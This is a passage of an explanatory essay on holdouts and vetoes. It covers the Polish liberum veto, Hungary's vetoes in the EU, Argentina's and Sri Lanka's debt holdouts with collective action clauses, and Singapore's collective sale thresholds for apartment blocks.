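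Evidence on how well pools work is mixed. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, negotiates licences that let other manufacturers make cheap versions of drugs for poorer countries. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that a patent became much more likely to be licensed in those countries once it was in the pool. But Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser found that inventors patented fewer improvements to sewing machines while that industry had a pool, from 1856 to 1877. A pool can also raise prices if it combines patents on rival products instead of patents that people need together, because the owners then stop competing.

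Owners who deal with each other repeatedly may not need a formal pool. Suppose the nine parking owners informally agree to charge 56 cents each. One of them could raise her fee to $2.78 and earn $77 that month instead of $28. If the others go back to $1 each in response, she earns $10 a month from then on. By the fourth month she has lost more than she gained, so an owner who expects to be there next year has good reason to keep the agreement.

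Semiconductor companies license large numbers of patents to each other on this basis, since each needs the others' inventions. In medicine, owners often accepted lower royalties when the total might have made a product unviable. This restraint doesn't depend on weak enforcement and may even need strong enforcement, because a company has little reason to trade licences with a rival whose patents it can safely ignore. It is much less likely from an owner who makes no products and so needs nothing from the others. Buchanan and Yoon also warned that a "genuine zealot" might be indifferent to compensation, and a zealot who wants the lot empty would be glad to see the agreement collapse.

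## Political vetoes in old Poland and the European Union

A veto in a parliament can cover everything the parliament does, whereas landowners and patent owners can withhold only what they own. The most notorious example comes from the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large state in eastern Europe that lasted from 1569 to 1795. From the mid-17th century, any deputy to its parliament, the Sejm, could shout "Nie pozwalam!" ("I do not allow it!") to end the session and void everything already agreed in it. This power was called the liberum veto, Latin for "free veto".

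The veto grew out of the idea that all nobles, rich or poor, had the same political rank. The nobles of each district elected deputies at a local assembly and gave them instructions, so overruling one deputy meant overruling a whole district. Other institutions of the time also required unanimity. Backvis (1975) quotes the British politician Edmund Burke, who compared the Polish rule with English juries, which had to be unanimous to convict or to acquit.

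The system worked as long as the minority gave way to the majority, which it normally did, according to ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto*. Each district assembly reduced its members' demands to one set of instructions, and further meetings dealt with contradictions before the Sejm met. Deputies who still objected usually gave in to persuasion or intimidation. Many decisions were unanimous under King Sigismund Vasa (reigned 1587–1632).

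An objection also did less damage in those days. At the Sejm of 1611, objections stopped some resolutions while others passed. Later deputies came to treat all the laws of a session as a whole, so an objection to one defeated them all. Someone who wanted to stop a larger army could then object to a minor tax instead of arguing against the army.

### The deputy who left

The best-known veto came in March 1652, during a Cossack uprising. Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Upytė in Lithuania, objected to extending the session past its legal time limit and walked out. According to Teologia Polityczna, nobody paid attention at first, and the other deputies were still discussing the extension when one of them protested and reminded the chamber of Siciński's objection. The presiding officer, Fredro, suspended the session in the hope that Siciński would return and withdraw his veto, but nobody could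 find him. After almost two days, Fredro sent everyone home, and the Sejm had passed nothing.

Siciński had vetoed only the extension, not the laws. But the deputies accepted that one man could overrule all of them without staying to hear their arguments. The system relied on persuasion, which was impossible once the objector had disappeared. Some historians suspect that he was acting for the magnate Janusz Radziwiłł, though there is no evidence that he was.

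In 1669 a deputy named Adam Olizar broke up a session before its time had run out. In 1688 a session ended before the deputies had even chosen a presiding officer. Vetoes wrecked half the sessions under John III Sobieski, who reigned from 1674 to 1696. Only 8 of 18 sessions passed any laws under his successor, Augustus II, and only one session did under Augustus III, who died in 1763.

About 150 sessions of the Sejm met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed nothing. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the liberum veto. The other 21 sessions failed without a deputy using it.

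### Buying one vote out of 170

A rule like this makes bribery cheap. Suppose a chamber has 170 deputies, and each has a 99% chance of refusing a certain bribe. If they decide independently, the chance that all refuse is 0.99^170, or about 18%. Someone who can offer the bribe to each deputy in turn will therefore probably find one who accepts, even though almost all of them are honest.

Defending a law is much more expensive than blocking one. If a foreign envoy offers 1,000 ducats for a veto, the king has to match that offer for all 170 deputies, at a cost of 170,000 ducats, because he doesn't know which one will sell. Under majority rule, the envoy would have to buy about half the chamber to defeat a law that everyone else supported.

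Magnates, the heads of the richest noble families, often didn't need to pay cash, since many deputies depended on them for land or jobs. Foreign courts did pay. The session of 1744 considered enlarging the army, at a time when Poland had fewer than 20,000 soldiers and Prussia had well over 100,000. During the session, the deputy Józef Wilczewski threw money down in front of the chamber and said it was a Prussian bribe. The session ended without a result.

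Wilczewski's confession was unusual. Much of the other evidence comes from diplomats' letters and accounts, and a diplomat had good reason to exaggerate what his money had achieved. Some deputies may also have accepted money for a veto they would have cast anyway. Nobody could tell from the veto itself whether a deputy had been paid, because paid and sincere deputies both said they were defending liberty. Both could also appeal to the extensive legal and doctrinal justification that the veto acquired in the 18th century, just when deputies were using it most (Grzeskowiak, 2004).

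An outsider who buys a veto is harder to deal with than a holdout, who still wants the law to pass eventually. Prussia wanted Poland to stay weak, and the Poles couldn't offer it a share of the gains from a stronger army without defeating the purpose of having one.

Poland's neighbours also promised each other to preserve the veto. In the 1720 Treaty of Potsdam, Russia and Prussia agreed to maintain it along with Poland's elected monarchy. In their 1764 alliance, they committed to preventing changes to the Polish constitution, by force if necessary.

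### How Poland escaped its own rule

Under ordinary procedure, a single deputy could veto a proposal to abolish the veto. The one way around this in Polish law was a confederation, a sworn association that nobles formed for some urgent purpose and that decided by majority. If the whole Sejm declared itself a confederation, it was called a confederated Sejm, and the liberum veto didn't apply.

Reformers used this procedure in 1764 to introduce majority voting for most economic and tax matters, and soon afterwards the Sejm outlawed binding instructions from the districts. When they tried to go further in 1766, Russia and Prussia made them back down. The Russian ambassador then had leading opponents arrested and deported, and in 1768 another confederated Sejm adopted the Cardinal Laws, which protected the veto on major matters of state and were supposed to last forever. Catherine the Great guaranteed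 these laws by treaty, which gave Russia a pretext to intervene if Poles tried to change them.

The veto lasted until May 3, 1791, when a confederated Sejm adopted a new constitution with majority rule. The constitution's supporters called the vote while many opponents were still away for Easter. The constitution also abolished confederations, since majority decisions no longer required an emergency procedure.

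Russia invaded the following year. In 1793 Russian troops surrounded a Sejm at Grodno while it approved the transfer of large territories to Russia and Prussia. That Sejm was also confederated, so the device that had protected Poland from obstruction by a single stubborn or corrupt deputy also prevented a brave one from vetoing the partition. A veto would hardly have stopped the Russian army, though. In 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left of the country.

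### Cause or symptom?

Many historians count the veto among the main causes of Poland's collapse. The political scientist Grzegorz Ekiert argues that it weakened the monarchy, produced anarchy and left the country open to invasion. Dalibor Roháč, another political scientist, partly credits it for Poland's limited government and religious tolerance at a time when much of Europe had neither. Both views can be right, because a rule that stops a king from persecuting people can also stop him from paying for an army.

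A different objection is that the veto was more a symptom than a cause. Poland had made decisions unanimously for generations before 1652. In the middle of that century it suffered a Cossack uprising and a Swedish invasion, while magnates became powerful enough to run their own foreign policies. A country like that might have been ungovernable under any voting rule. Teologia Polityczna adds that the Siciński affair overshadowed the achievements of the old parliament, and attributes some of the veto's reputation abroad to the French edition of a lively book by the historian Władysław Konopczyński.

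Poland's neighbours Russia and Prussia spent money and signed treaties to preserve the veto, which suggests that it was more than a symptom of Poland's decline. Both knew Polish politics well and would not have done this for a rule that made no difference. The veto probably didn't start the decline, but it gave magnates and foreign courts an easy way to stop anyone from reversing it.

### The EU's vetoes

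The European Union is much less exposed to a single refusal. Its member states decide most matters by qualified majority, which usually requires 55% of the states (15 out of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. But sanctions and other foreign policy, most tax laws, the seven-year budget and the admission of new members require unanimity. A veto in these areas blocks one decision and leaves the rest of EU law intact. The person who casts it also represents a national government, which has to live with the consequences and keep working with the other 26 governments.

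Hungary has been the most prominent user of the veto in recent years, mostly over Ukraine. Viktor Orbán, its prime minister from 2010 to 2026, also had a long dispute with the European Commission, the EU's executive. By December 2022, the EU had frozen more than €30 billion intended for Hungary because of concerns about corruption and the independence of the country's courts.

On December 13, 2023, the day before a summit on Ukraine, the Commission decided that Hungary had reformed its courts sufficiently, and it made up to €10.2 billion available to the country. According to Euronews (2023), more than €11.5 billion in regional development funds remained frozen, along with money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

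The summit had to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, and Orbán was opposed. DW reported that he left the room at German chancellor Olaf Scholz's suggestion, and the other 26 leaders agreed to the talks without him. He then returned and blocked €50 billion in aid to Ukraine. He wanted the rest of Hungary's money before he would consider lifting that veto. "Not half, then a quarter, but it must get the whole thing," he said of Hungary, in an interview quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Orban blocks EU aid for Ukraine after membership talks agreed*.

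The Commission appears to have released €10.2 billion in exchange for Orbán leaving the room. Casert's *EU parliament opens a court case over the decision to release funds* reports that members of several groups in the European Parliament called the payment a bargaining chip. In March 2024 the Parliament asked the EU's highest court to annul the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) summarises the advice of Tamara Ćapeta, an independent adviser to the judges. She thought the court should annul the decision because the Commission had released the money before the reforms were in force and had not explained why. But she found that the Parliament had not substantiated its claim that the Commission misused its powers. Her opinion doesn't bind the judges.

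So there is good evidence that Hungary got the money too early, but the evidence of a trade is mostly the timing. If there was a trade, it was an unusual bribe, because the EU had already set the money aside for Hungary and the Commission gave up its means of making Hungary finish the reforms.

### A veto every year

Orbán did less well with the €50 billion. He lifted his veto at a special summit on February 1, 2024, without getting the rest of the frozen funds. Hungary had also asked for a yearly review, with unanimous approval needed for the aid to continue. OSW (2024), a Polish research institute, explains that the other states refused because Hungary could then have vetoed each new instalment. The European Council's *Conclusions* (2024) instead provide for a yearly debate and a possible review after two years, and a qualified majority decides on the payments.

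This refusal was important because renewing consent to a four-year programme every year gives a government four chances to ask for a concession instead of one. EU sanctions on Russia had this weakness, because most of them expired every six months unless all 27 states renewed them. In January 2025 Hungary held up a renewal until the Commission made a statement about protecting its energy supplies. In March it agreed to another renewal after the EU removed several people from the sanctions list.

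The same deadline threatened the EU's freeze on about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets. If Hungary had refused a renewal, Russia could have asked for its money back. In December 2025, the EU made the freeze indefinite under a treaty article on economic emergencies, which requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the change.

Hungary had already lost its vote on one decision about income from these assets. It was blocking military aid to Ukraine, so EU officials looked for a way to spend the income without its consent. They argued in 2024 that Hungary had no say because it had abstained from the earlier agreement to set the money aside. Hungary sued over the first payment, of about €1.4 billion. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on September 9, 2026, as reported in *EU Court rejects Hungary's lawsuit against use of revenues from Russian assets*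 (2026).

### Oil for a loan

The leaders had hoped to use the Russian assets themselves to back a loan to Ukraine. Belgium, where most of the assets are, feared that Russia would hold it liable, and the plan failed. In December 2025, the leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia had not wanted to take part, and the loan would not affect their financial obligations (European Council, 2025). The other 24 states would back the loan.

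That should have made a Hungarian veto pointless, since Hungary would neither pay for the loan nor guarantee it. But using the EU budget as security meant amending the seven-year spending plan, which required a unanimous vote, so Hungary could still block the loan.

In late January 2026, a Russian strike hit a pumping station on the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil through Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia, and deliveries stopped. In February, Hungary announced that it would veto the loan, as Meduza (2026) reported, and it also blocked a new round of sanctions on Russia. The EU offered in March to pay for repairs to the pipeline, but Orbán wouldn't change his position until deliveries resumed. "If there is oil, there will be money," he said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

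Orbán lost the parliamentary election in April to Péter Magyar. The oil began to flow again on April 22, and the EU's ambassadors approved the loan and the sanctions the same day. Orbán's outgoing government, still in office, lifted the veto itself.

Whether this was extortion depends on the baseline. Hungary threatened a loan it didn't have to pay for, and Ukraine could have run short of money by June, which seems to fit the definition. But Hungary was asking for oil it had been receiving until January, under a transit agreement that runs until 2029. If the baseline is the pipeline in working order, Hungary was trying to recover a loss. OSW's *Oil for a loan* (2026) suggests that Ukraine was using the damage to end the oil trade for good. It notes doubts about the extent of the damage and the pace of repairs, and Ukraine had refused to let EU observers look. Each country may have been withholding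 something the other needed.

The same analysis describes another reward for the veto, which is votes at home. Orbán's party made the oil dispute a centrepiece of its election campaign and accused Ukraine of threatening Hungary's energy security. A veto that wins votes benefits the government using it even if other governments refuse to bargain. The election ended the veto's campaign value, but oil deliveries resumed at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

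### Hungary's reasons

Orbán's government denied blackmailing anyone. It said other European leaders were blackmailing Hungary by withholding funds that belonged to it and pressing it to pay for a war it opposed. Babel reports that Orbán objected in 2023 to giving Ukraine large sums from the EU budget. In 2025 Hungary refused to sign any summit conclusions on Ukraine, to protest what it called a policy of supporting the war, according to European Pravda's *Hungary and Slovakia refuse to sign EU summit conclusions on Ukraine* (2025).

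Some of Orbán's objections were probably sincere. Hungary has no coast and relied heavily on Russian oil, and many Hungarians feared that the war would spread. But someone who thinks a loan will prolong the war should still think so after the oil starts flowing, and someone who thinks Ukraine shouldn't get €50 billion should not change their mind in return for a payment to Hungary. Orbán's willingness to trade suggests that even his sincere objections were not strong enough to explain the vetoes.

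Hungary's complaint about minority rights is more convincing. A Hungarian-speaking minority lives in western Ukraine, and a 2017 law restricted teaching in minority languages. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises European governments, also criticised the law. The demand was also clearly relevant to the decision, because countries that want to join the EU are supposed to protect their minorities.

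Magyar's government kept pressing Ukraine over the rights of its Hungarian minority. In June 2026, Hungary let the first part of Ukraine's membership talks go ahead after securing recognition of its concerns about the minority, according to Jarábik (2026) in *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?*. By September it was blocking the next steps until Ukraine passed laws on minority rights. Hungary's foreign minister, Anita Orbán, said Ukraine was already working on them, according to Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026). Ukraine then changed its rules on minority languages. Hungary lifted half of its remaining objections but kept the last two blocks of talks closed, Zoria (2026) reported on October 27 in *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*. On November 20, Euronews (2026) reported that Hungary would drop its veto on the outstanding issues too.

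The minority benefited from this. Ukraine's parliament might never have changed the rules if a majority of EU states could have let the talks proceed. But Hungary got at least some of what it wanted and still kept part of its veto, which it can use again. All 27 states must agree to open and close each block of talks, and each must then ratify Ukraine's membership. Kyiv Post's *The Referendum Trap* (2026) argued in June that Hungary had only moved its veto to the end of the process.

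The EU also lifted anti-corruption restrictions on €4.2 billion for Hungary in October, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). On the day of the November report about Ukraine, the Commission partly cleared a €10 billion recovery payment. The timing resembles December 2023, but Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) links the payment to reforms. The new government had its own reasons to carry out those reforms, since it had promised to end the dispute. Any payment will look suspicious as long as the EU is both judging Hungary's reforms and asking for its consent.

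### Ways round a refusal

The EU has several ways to act when one member objects, and they leave the objector with very different amounts of protection.

Enhanced cooperation, the procedure behind the €90 billion loan, lets a group of at least nine states go ahead within the EU's institutions while the others stay out. This protects sincere objectors, who neither pay nor have to follow the resulting rules. It also leaves a holdout with little bargaining power, provided the group can act alone. The loan showed how a plan can still fail if one step requires every state's agreement.

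Constructive abstention works in a similar way for foreign policy. A state formally declares that it is abstaining, and the decision passes without binding it, though it must not obstruct what the others do. If the abstaining states make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population, the decision fails. Cyprus used the procedure in 2008 to stay out of an EU mission to Kosovo. Orbán's walk out of the summit room had much the same effect with less formality, and Euronews' *Passerelles, 7. cikk, kávészünetek* (2026) lists such "coffee breaks" in its title beside the formal treaty procedures. Both methods depend on the objector's cooperation, so they help a government that only wants to record its disapproval but don't work on one that wants to stop the decision or be paid for allowing it.

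A majority legal basis needs no such cooperation. Lawyers look for a treaty article that covers the proposal and requires only a qualified majority, as they did for the frozen Russian assets. This defeats a holdout completely, but a sincere objector loses the veto too and has to obey the decision. Choosing an article for its voting rule also strains the treaties.

Conditions on EU funds give the other states something to withhold in return. Since 2021, a qualified majority has been able to suspend payments to a country when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. Hungary and Poland opposed this power and blocked the entire seven-year budget in late 2020, until EU leaders promised to delay using it. The conditions are meant to protect public money rather than to punish vetoes, and they can even encourage vetoes, because a government with billions frozen in Brussels has a strong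 reason to look for something to trade for the money.

The harshest measure is to suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7 of the EU treaty. This requires the other leaders to agree unanimously that the country has seriously and persistently violated the EU's values. For years Hungary and Poland could protect each other by vetoing that finding.

The EU could instead abolish more of its vetoes. A treaty provision called a passerelle allows the leaders to move a subject from unanimity to majority voting without rewriting the treaties. But the leaders must use it unanimously, any national parliament can stop them within six months, and it doesn't apply to defence. Every state must ratify a full treaty change, so a government that profits from its veto can block both routes. Small countries that have never abused their vetoes may also want to keep them, because they fear that larger ones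 would outvote them on taxes or foreign policy.

A confederated Sejm could set the veto aside by declaring itself a different kind of body. The EU has no equivalent, but its members can sign a separate treaty outside the EU's own. In December 2011, Britain vetoed a change to the EU treaties on budget discipline. Three months later, 25 of the 27 members signed their own agreement, which took effect once 12 euro countries had ratified it, so no single country could hold it up.

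## Letting a large majority bind the rest

The 25 governments that signed their own budget treaty could leave Britain out of it, but some plans, such as a debt settlement or the sale of an apartment block, have to include the people who object. The most common solution is to let a large majority bind everyone else. Under a 75% rule, objectors can stop a plan only if they hold more than 25% of the votes. In a Sejm of 170 deputies, an envoy who wanted to wreck a law would then have had to bribe 43 deputies instead of one.

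### Argentina's creditors

Argentina shows what can happen without such a rule. At the end of 2001, during a depression, it defaulted on $81.3 billion owed to private creditors, the largest government default up to that time. According to Guzman's *An Analysis of Argentina's 2001 Default Resolution* (2016), the debt consisted of 150 different bonds in six currencies, issued under the laws of eight jurisdictions. More than half a million people and institutions held them. None of the bonds had a clause that let most of the holders accept new terms on behalf of all.

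A creditor who refused a settlement could not stop the others from accepting it, but could still gain by refusing. Suppose a country owes 100 to each of ten creditors and can afford only 400. If all ten accept 40, they share the loss equally. If nine accept 34, the country can pay the tenth 94. Each creditor would like to be the tenth, but if they all wait for the others to accept less, there is no settlement.

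In 2005 Argentina offered new bonds worth 25 to 29 cents for each dollar of the old ones, according to Cadwalader's *US Second Circuit Requires Argentina to Pay Defaulted Sovereign Debt*. Creditors holding 76% of the debt accepted, and the total rose to about 92% when Argentina reopened the exchange in 2010. Cruces and Samples (2016), in *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"*, report an average of 95% for 34 government debt restructurings between 1997 and 2013. Argentina came close to that average even though its creditors lost about 73% of what they were owed, compared with the usual 37%.

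### Buying the right to refuse

Many of the original lenders were small savers who couldn't afford to sue a government in New York, but some hedge funds could. If refusing is worth 25 cents on the dollar to a saver and 80 cents to a fund with good lawyers, the fund can buy the bond for 30 cents and both are better off. A veto that people can sell will tend to end up with whoever can get the most out of it. Even if none of the original creditors would have held out, one of them could sell to someone who would.

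The best-known buyer was NML Capital, a subsidiary of Paul Singer's hedge fund Elliott Management. It bought some bonds for as little as 10 cents on the dollar in December 2008, seven years after the default. Guzman estimated from court records and market prices that NML paid an average of 29 cents on the dollar for the bonds whose purchase dates are known. If it paid the same average for the rest, its bonds cost about $177 million in total. Argentina paid NML $2.4 billion for them in 2016, almost 14 times as much.

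Interest explains much of this return. New York law added 9% a year to overdue payments. One series of bonds also paid an interest rate that rose with the perceived risk of lending to Argentina, and after the default the rate reached 101% a year. NML bought some of that series in 2008, so it collected interest for a risk it had never taken.

These funds look like strategic holdouts, because a fund that paid 10 cents for each dollar of debt could have made a large profit by accepting the 2010 offer. Someone who lent Argentina a full dollar in 1998 and refuses 30 cents for it may instead feel cheated.

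Singer has argued that his firm helps the market for government debt. The argument has some merit, because a government that could pay but would rather not is more likely to pay if creditors can sue it. Savers who want to sell a defaulted bond also get more for it when the buyers include funds that can sue. Guzman disagrees, and he later had a stake in the question as the Argentine economy minister who negotiated the country's next restructuring.

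A legislature can make it less attractive to buy debt in order to refuse a settlement, while leaving the original lenders free to refuse. New York used to ban people from buying debts in order to sue over them. Elliott bought Peruvian debt in 1996 for about half its face value, and a trial court ruled for Peru under this ban. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1999, reasoning that Elliott had wanted full payment and meant to sue only if it didn't get it. In 2004 New York abolished the ban for purchases above $500,000. Belgium, by contrast, limits what a creditor can recover if it bought a government's debt very cheaply and there are other signs of abuse, such as a habit of suing. Such a limit leaves an original lender's claim intact but lowers the price at which that lender can sell it.

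### The 0.6% who stopped the payments

Winning in court didn't get the funds their money, because most government property is immune from seizure. In 2012 NML persuaded a court in Ghana to hold an Argentine navy ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release.

The funds had more success with the pari passu clause (Latin for "on equal footing"), in which Argentina had promised to rank its payments on the old bonds at least equally with its other foreign debts. Argentina was paying the new bonds but not the old ones, and in 2005 it had passed a law against paying creditors who refused the exchange. Thomas Griesa, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Argentina had broken the clause. His "ratable payment" order required Argentina to pay the funds everything it owed them whenever it paid what was due on the new bonds. The appeals court upheld his interpretation in October 2012 in *NML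 Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (FindLaw, 2012), and the US Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

Griesa's order also applied to the banks that forwarded Argentina's payments, so Argentina couldn't get around it by ignoring him. The creditors who first won the ruling held only 0.6% of the defaulted debt, but they could now stop payments to the 92% who had settled. This was a much stronger veto than the right to sue for their own money. In 2000, a Brussels appeals court had let Elliott use such a clause to block Peru's payments to other bondholders, but lawyers still disagreed about what the clause meant.

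Argentina might have paid the funds if it had not made another promise. It had guaranteed creditors who accepted its offer that they could have any better terms it voluntarily offered to others before the end of 2014. This resembles a land developer's promise to pay every owner the same price, which limits what the last owner can demand. But a developer can walk away from the site, whereas Argentina was under a court order. Its lawyers could have argued that paying under an order was not voluntary. If they had lost, Argentina would have owed nearly all its creditors the full value of their original bonds.

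On July 30, 2014, Argentina missed an interest payment on the new bonds. It had sent the money to the Bank of New York Mellon, but the bank would not pass it on for fear of violating Griesa's order.

Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and wanted Argentina to borrow abroad again. In February 2016 his government offered creditors covered by the order 70% of their claims, or 72.5% if they settled within two weeks, according to the Second Circuit's *Attestor Value v. Republic of Argentina* (2019). It offered other holdouts 150% of their original principal. NML got 75% of its claim, which implies a claim of about $3.2 billion, and Argentina also paid legal fees. That April, Argentina borrowed $16.5 billion and paid $9.3 billion to the creditors who had sued, according to the Express Tribune's *Argentina pays 'vulture funds' to end debt saga*. Guzman put the total at about $12 billion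 if every holdout accepted.

Some of the money went to creditors whom Griesa had allowed to share in NML's victory. Next time, a creditor might refuse and wait for somebody else to sue.

The creditors who accepted in 2005 did better than these figures suggest. Their new bonds paid extra if Argentina's economy grew quickly, which it did. Cruces and Samples calculated that by 2015 the exchange was worth about half of what a holdout with a 2008 court judgment could claim, a much smaller gap than the one between 29 cents and a dollar.

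### Collective action clauses

A collective action clause lets a large majority of bondholders change the terms for all of them. English-law bonds had long included such clauses, but they became normal in New York-law bonds only after Mexico included one in a bond in 2003. Argentina included them in its 2005 bonds, with a separate vote for each series.

When each bond series votes separately, objectors can defeat a change in one series even if the others accept it. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, creditors defeated the change in about half of its foreign-law bonds, and Greece paid those holders in full. In 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published model clauses that also let a government combine the votes of several series. The clauses give the government a choice of three voting methods. The table shows what an objector would need to defeat each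 method, for a country with 12 series of $1 billion that trade at 40 cents on the dollar.

| Voting method | Consent needed | Smallest stake that can keep a series out | Cost at 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series by series | 75% of the series | Just over $250 million of that series | $100 million |
| Two-limb | Two-thirds of all the series together, and more than half of each | $500 million of that series | $200 million |
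| Single-limb | 75% of all the series together | Just over $3 billion across all the series | $1.2 billion |

In practice, the price would rise as the buyer bought more, so the larger stakes would cost more than this. The single-limb method is the hardest to block because a fund can't concentrate its money on one small series.

A single-limb vote is also the most dangerous kind for a minority. If one series is worth $10 billion and two others are worth $1 billion each, the holders of the large one could outvote everybody else and approve a deal that suits only their own bond. The model therefore allows a single-limb vote only if the government makes the same offer, or the same choice of offers, to every series. This stops the majority from openly awarding itself better terms, but identical offers can still hurt some holders more than others. Someone whose bond was due next month gives up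 more by accepting a 20-year bond than someone whose old bond had 25 years left.

In 2020 Argentina and Ecuador carried out the first large restructurings with the new clauses. Ecuador replaced all of its $17.4 billion of bonds after nearly all the holders agreed. Two investment funds asked a New York judge to stop the vote, and she refused. Argentina restructured about $65 billion of foreign-law bonds. Creditors with 93.5% of the debt accepted, and the clauses let Argentina exchange 99% of it. Both governments finished within months. But large investors who together could block Argentina's vote rejected its first offer in April, worth roughly 40 cents on the dollar, and held out until August for about 55.

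### Choosing who gets to vote

A government that can combine votes can try to choose the combination that gives it the result it wants. Argentina's original 2020 terms would have allowed this in two steps.

Suppose a country has three series of bonds, each worth $100 million, and holders of 95%, 85% and 35% of them accept its offer. A two-limb vote fails because the third series is below half. The government first removes the third series after the votes are in, which is called redesignation. The other two then pass with 90% support between them, and their holders get new bonds. The government then makes another offer to holders of the new bonds and the third series together, using the single-limb method. Creditors called this second step the Pac-Man strategy. If everyone with a new bond votes yes, the total is $235 million out of $300 million, or 78%. The third series is now bound, although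 holders of 65% of it voted no.

The people with new bonds would probably agree if the second offer were slightly better than what they had. They had already taken their loss and had no reason to want anyone else to escape it.

Creditors objected strongly to this, and Argentina rewrote the clauses in its new bonds to restrict both steps. But redesignation isn't always an abuse. If one fund has bought half of a small series, dropping that series can save a settlement that everyone else wants. The government uses the same power to get past a purchased veto as to isolate sincere objectors, and no one can tell from the vote count which it is doing.

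### A quarter of one bond

Sri Lanka stopped paying its foreign debts in 2022. One of its bonds, worth $1 billion and due that July, had a collective action clause, but its holders' votes could not be pooled with those of other bondholders. Hamilton Reserve Bank, based in St Kitts and Nevis, held $250.19 million of the bond, $190,000 more than a quarter. In June 2022 it sued in New York for full payment.

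Sri Lanka put its settlement to bondholders in late 2024. Every series reached the required majority except the 2022 bond, where support was 73.13%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sri Lanka's Bondholders Sign Off on $12.55 Bln Debt Overhaul*. If Hamilton voted none of its stake in favour, holders of about 97.5% of the rest of that bond supported the settlement. Under the single-limb method, Hamilton would have held about 2% of the vote.

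The clause still limited the damage. Hamilton's stake protected its own claim, but Sri Lanka completed its settlement on the other bonds, and most of the other holders of the 2022 bond could exchange theirs voluntarily.

In November 2023 Judge Denise Cote also gave Sri Lanka time to negotiate by pausing the lawsuit for six months, and she later extended the pause. The United States, France and Britain had supported the request for a pause, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SDNY Stays Lawsuit Against Sri Lanka to Allow Debt Restructuring to Proceed*. A commentary on Mondaq, *Enforcement Case of the Month Hamilton Reserve Bank v Sri Lanka*, raises the concern that this gave governments some of the protection of bankruptcy, which lenders had assumed no government could get. If so, lenders may charge governments more for loans.

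The case then turned to who really owns the bonds. In April 2025 Cote let Sri Lanka investigate whether Hamilton was holding them for someone else, which could lead to dismissal, The Morning reported. Hamilton refused to hand over its depositors' records, Fernando (2025) reported in *HRB declines to reveal depositor data*. In March 2026 Cote allowed Sri Lanka to submit further expert testimony that the bank was not the true owner, according to *SL-HRB litigation* (Fernando, 2026). By then, nearly four years after suing, Hamilton had still not won the payment it wanted. Long delays like this make buying a veto a worse investment, even though the buyer keeps the veto.

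### Selling a neighbour's home in Singapore

A majority can do much more harm by forcing the sale of a home than by binding bondholders. A bond is worth the same amount of money to anyone who holds it, apart from what they can get by suing, but a home may be worth far more to the family in it than to anyone else.

Since 1999 Singapore has let a large majority of owners sell a whole apartment development, usually to a developer who will demolish it. A sale has needed support from owners holding 90% of both the shares in the development and the floor area if the buildings are less than ten years old, and 80% of both if they are older. In September 2026 parliament passed an act lowering the figure to 70% for developments aged 40 to 59 years and 65% for those of 60 years or more, from a date the law minister chooses.

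The minister, Edwin Tong, argued that owners of old buildings often could neither afford repairs nor sell. Replacing a single lift can cost S$200,000 to S$300,000. About 20,000 private homes, in close to 250 developments, are at least 40 years old, according to *Lower collective sale thresholds address upkeep cost of old properties, facilitate renewal* (Ng, 2026).

In a development of 100 equal apartments, it takes 21 owners to block a sale under an 80% rule and 36 under a 65% rule. One large investor may be able to block a sale alone. A lawyer quoted in EdgeProp's *Review of en bloc consent threshold* gave the example of someone who owns the car park lots and has about 20% of the development. A 65% rule makes such a stake less useful for blocking a sale, but it also means that up to 35 owners can lose their homes against their will.

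Those families can object to a tribunal or the High Court on limited grounds. A sale must be in good faith, judged by the price, how the owners divide the money, and any connection between the buyer and the owners. An owner can also object if the money would not pay off the mortgage or would be less than the apartment cost, as when someone bought for S$2 million in a boom and would receive S$1.8 million. These grounds protect owners from being cheated, but they don't cover what a home is worth to the person living in it, so a widow who paid S$300,000 in 1985 and wants to die at home has no case, however great the loss would be to her.

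The good-faith test can stop a sale, though. In 2009 Singapore's highest court cancelled the S$500 million sale of the Horizon Towers development. The sale committee had failed to pursue a higher offer, and two of its members had bought extra apartments there with borrowed money before promoting the sale. The case shows that a majority vote protects owners poorly if its organisers want a quick sale more than a good price.

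Objectors also have to deal with repeated attempts. Each yearly renewal in the EU gave a government another chance to obstruct. In an apartment block, the majority gets the repeated chances, and it has to succeed only once to override the owners who want to stay. The 2026 changes partly address this. According to *Proposed Amendments to the Collective Sale Regime* (Singapore Ministry of Law, 2026), starting an attempt will require support from 35% of the owners, up from 20% or 25%. Organisers will have six months instead of twelve to collect signatures, and the restrictions on trying again after a failure will last three years instead of two. Some members of parliament worried that the shorter signing period would increase the pressure on elderly owners to sign quickly.

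Few sales go through even with majority voting. EdgeProp counted two successful residential sales in a single year. Stubborn owners are part of the reason, but taxes and high asking prices also deter developers. Stacked Homes' *Developers face easier time selling large enbloc projects* (2026) notes that attempts at large sales have had a low success rate in recent years.

### Israel asks why an owner refuses

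Under Israeli law, the reason for a refusal matters as well as the number of people who refuse. In a redevelopment scheme called *pinui-binui* ("evacuation and construction"), a developer replaces old apartment buildings with larger ones, gives each owner a new apartment, and sells the rest. A sincere objector therefore loses less than in Singapore, where owners get money and must find another home.

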